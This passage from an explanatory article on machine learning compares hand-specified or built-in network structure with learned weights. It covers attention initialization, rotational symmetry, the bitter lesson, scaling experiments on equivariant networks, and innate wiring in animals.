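| CIFAR-100 | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet, 150 passes | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet, 300 passes with a recipe designed for transformers | 72.1% | 72.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the formula worked as well as copying the attention weights from the trained network (91.4% and 91.2%). Two short equations therefore captured nearly everything in those weights that was useful as a starting point. Trockman and Kolter speculate that people could use domain knowledge to "program" models before training.

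They expected the largest gains on the smallest datasets, since the new starting weights should act as an inductive bias suited to images. But the gain did not grow when they trained on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results suggest that much of the benefit is easier training, because a longer and better-suited recipe reduced the gain from about four points to about half a point on the same images. The formula also helped language models less, reducing perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 28.9 to 28.2. A trained GPT-2 has noticeably different patterns in its weights, so the formula was probably a poorer match for language models.

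Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, initialized attention to imitate convolution. They reported that transformers initialized this way match convolutional networks on small datasets and can still learn other patterns from large ones. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) points out that training may not preserve this structure, because it exists only in how the queries and keys happen to interact.

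### Symmetry as a further tie

A network is *equivariant* to a transformation if transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way: f(g · x) = g · f(x). Convolution is equivariant to shifts, and designers can add equivariance to rotations by tying more weights together. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) does this for quarter-turns in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Each filter exists in four orientations, and a quarter-turn of the image rotates the responses and moves them to the next orientation. The weights that mix the four sets of responses depend only on the angle between the orientations, so there are four blocks of weights instead of 16. The network has a sixth as many parameters as the original.

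Hölzl and colleagues trained both networks on nine datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 images. They then repeated the comparison with networks they had pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy in percent for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary | With symmetry | Ordinary, pretrained | With symmetry, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 29.1 | 57.0 | 86.3 | 82.2 |
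| Cat and dog breeds | 56.1 | 71.4 | 95.7 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.1 | 75.7 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Food | 69.4 | 79.0 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
| Tissue slides | 83.2 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |

Without pretraining, symmetry helped on all nine datasets, by ten points on average. The gain was smaller on larger datasets and roughly followed the line

gain = 52.74 − 9.72 × log₁₀(number of images)

which gives 17 points at 5,000 images, 7 at 50,000 and nothing at about 267,000. After pretraining, the symmetric network was almost three points worse on average. Its score on CIFAR-100 was also lower with pretraining than without, so the short final training may have put it at a disadvantage.

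The line is a rough guide at best, because it comes from nine datasets that differ in subject and difficulty as well as size. The largest, the tissue slides, is a yes-or-no task that leaves less room for improvement. Training on random subsets of a single dataset would isolate the effect of size. The result does agree with *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), which models the small-scale turbulence that fluid simulations cannot resolve. Symmetry helped most there with little data and few parameters. But when the model received only a single point of the flow as input, the symmetric version did worse at every amount of data, because the missing information mattered more.

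Too much symmetry can also reduce performance. Hölzl and colleagues tried a version whose final features were the same for every orientation of the image, so the classifier had no information about which way up the image was. This version scored five points lower than one that kept the orientation. In photographs, the sky is usually at the top, and a network can use that. Similarly, *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) found that imposing full symmetry on pretrained vision models made them less accurate.

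### The bitter lesson and the evidence at scale

The 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, makes the best-known argument against built-in knowledge. It draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers built in what people knew about the task. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better.

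DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from human Go games before it played against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and learned only from its own games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

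However, AlphaGo Zero kept a good deal of human design, including the rules of Go, a convolutional network, a search procedure and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. These are facts about the game or general methods, whereas human games reflect players' judgments about good play, which can be wrong. The example is therefore better evidence for dropping fallible knowledge than for dropping structure that is certainly correct.

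The laws of motion are the same in every direction, and a neural network can be designed with this symmetry built in. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), many recent models of molecules and materials instead use ordinary transformers and learn the symmetry from randomly rotated training examples, a method known as data augmentation. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules and no longer has the built-in symmetry of AlphaFold 2. Designers have made this change mainly because ordinary transformers are simpler to program and need less computation for similar accuracy.

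Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches by training transformers to predict how colliding objects move. When the number of training examples was small, the symmetric transformer did much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap, provided that training passed over the data thousands of times. When data were practically unlimited, however, the symmetric transformer still had about half the error of the ordinary one at the same computing budget C. The fitted curves were

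ordinary: error = 1.03 / C^0.268
symmetric: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The numerator sets the height of each curve, and the exponent sets how fast the error falls. If these values were exact, the ordinary transformer would improve slightly faster and catch up at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the two curves may never meet. The operation count is also idealized. In practice, the symmetric network ran less efficiently, and training times for the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten.

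Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an even stronger effect. They trained networks to predict the forces between atoms in 34 million molecules. As computing power increased, the error fell faster in networks with built-in symmetry than in one without, so the gap between them widened. A penalty that encouraged an ordinary network to respect the symmetry did not have the same benefit. The networks also came from different research groups and process atoms in different ways, which could have affected the comparison. But within one family of networks, representing directions in more detail also made the error fall faster, which is harder to attribute to such differences. Each model had to fit on a single graphics processor, so the results do not cover the largest models in use.

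Other studies disagree with one another. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites one earlier comparison that found no advantage for symmetric networks in classifying images, and another in which ordinary networks could not match symmetric ones at labelling images on a sphere, even with larger networks and more data. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites cases in which augmentation worked better with little data but built-in symmetry improved faster as data increased, the reverse of the usual expectation. The symmetric networks in these cases turned each part of the input to a standard orientation before processing it, so how the symmetry is built in may also matter.

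In much of the evidence, the benefit of building in a symmetry depends on whether the symmetry is exact. For photographs, where rotation is only approximately irrelevant, the benefit disappeared with enough data. In two large experiments on physical systems, where the symmetry is exact, the benefit persisted or grew. AlphaFold 3 shows that even exact structure may not be worth the computing and programming it requires.

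### Innate wiring and distilled priors

Animals seem to contradict the bitter lesson. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that many animals can do difficult things almost from birth. A foal can walk within hours, and a young spider can hunt without practice. They have had too little experience to learn these skills, so evolution must have built much of the wiring for them into their brains.

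Zador also argued that the genome is too small to specify this wiring connection by connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits. A brain with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 connections per neuron has 100 trillion connections, and identifying each connection's target takes about 37 bits. A full list would be roughly 600,000 times too long for the genome. Genes must encode compact rules that each determine many connections, as nine numbers determine a whole convolutional layer. The controller for a simulated swimmer described earlier, which Zador helped design, applies this idea to a very small nervous system.

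The argument supports built-in structure in general more than weights that a person chooses one by one. Innate wiring means an individual animal needs less experience, but evolution selected this wiring across vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Counting only the individual's experience therefore leaves out most of the information that shaped the wiring. The same problem arises when a language model writes a network's weights.

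A designer who knows what kinds of rules are likely, but not which weights would favour them, can use training to find such weights. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this for language. They began with a Bayesian model that assigns a probability, before seeing any data, to every artificial language that can be built from a few basic operations, with higher probabilities for simpler languages. They sampled many languages from this model and adjusted a network's starting weights until the network could learn each one from a short period of training on a few sentences.

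The resulting network could learn new artificial languages from few examples, as the Bayesian model can. It could also learn some English grammar from ordinary sentences, which was impractical for the Bayesian model. The designer specified the prior exactly, but gradient training produced the weights, so they are not hand-specified in the sense used here. The method also replaces scarce real examples with many artificial ones, which takes computation and requires the artificial languages to share something with the real one.

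### What this predicts for fully specified weights

Extra examples do not improve a fully specified network, so its advantage over a trained one should be largest when examples are few and shrink as they are added. Whether the advantage reverses depends on how accurate the specification is. For ten-digit addition, a correct set of weights cannot be improved, so a trained network can at best match it. For photographs, a trained network should overtake a fully specified one, and sooner than it overtakes a partly specified one, because a designer who sets every weight has more chances to be wrong. Even fixed wavelets, which specify only the first layers and leave the rest to training, lost their lead on CIFAR-10 somewhere between 100 and 500 images. A trained network needed only 50 steps to match the digit network that Claude wrote.

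The symmetry experiments suggest that the advantage of built-in structure will also be smaller against a pretrained network. Hölzl and colleagues found that pretraining helped the ordinary network most on the datasets where built-in symmetry had helped most. A designer can keep some of the advantage by specifying less, as in the experiment where training adjusted four settings of each wavelet, or by removing the constraints partway through training, as d'Ascoli and colleagues did.

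These predictions may be too favourable to hand-specified weights. Convolution, wavelets and rotational symmetry survived years of testing, while researchers abandoned many other structures that did not help. Weights written for a new task have not been tested in this way, and the randomly chosen wavelets show that a poor specification can be worse than none, even with 100 examples.
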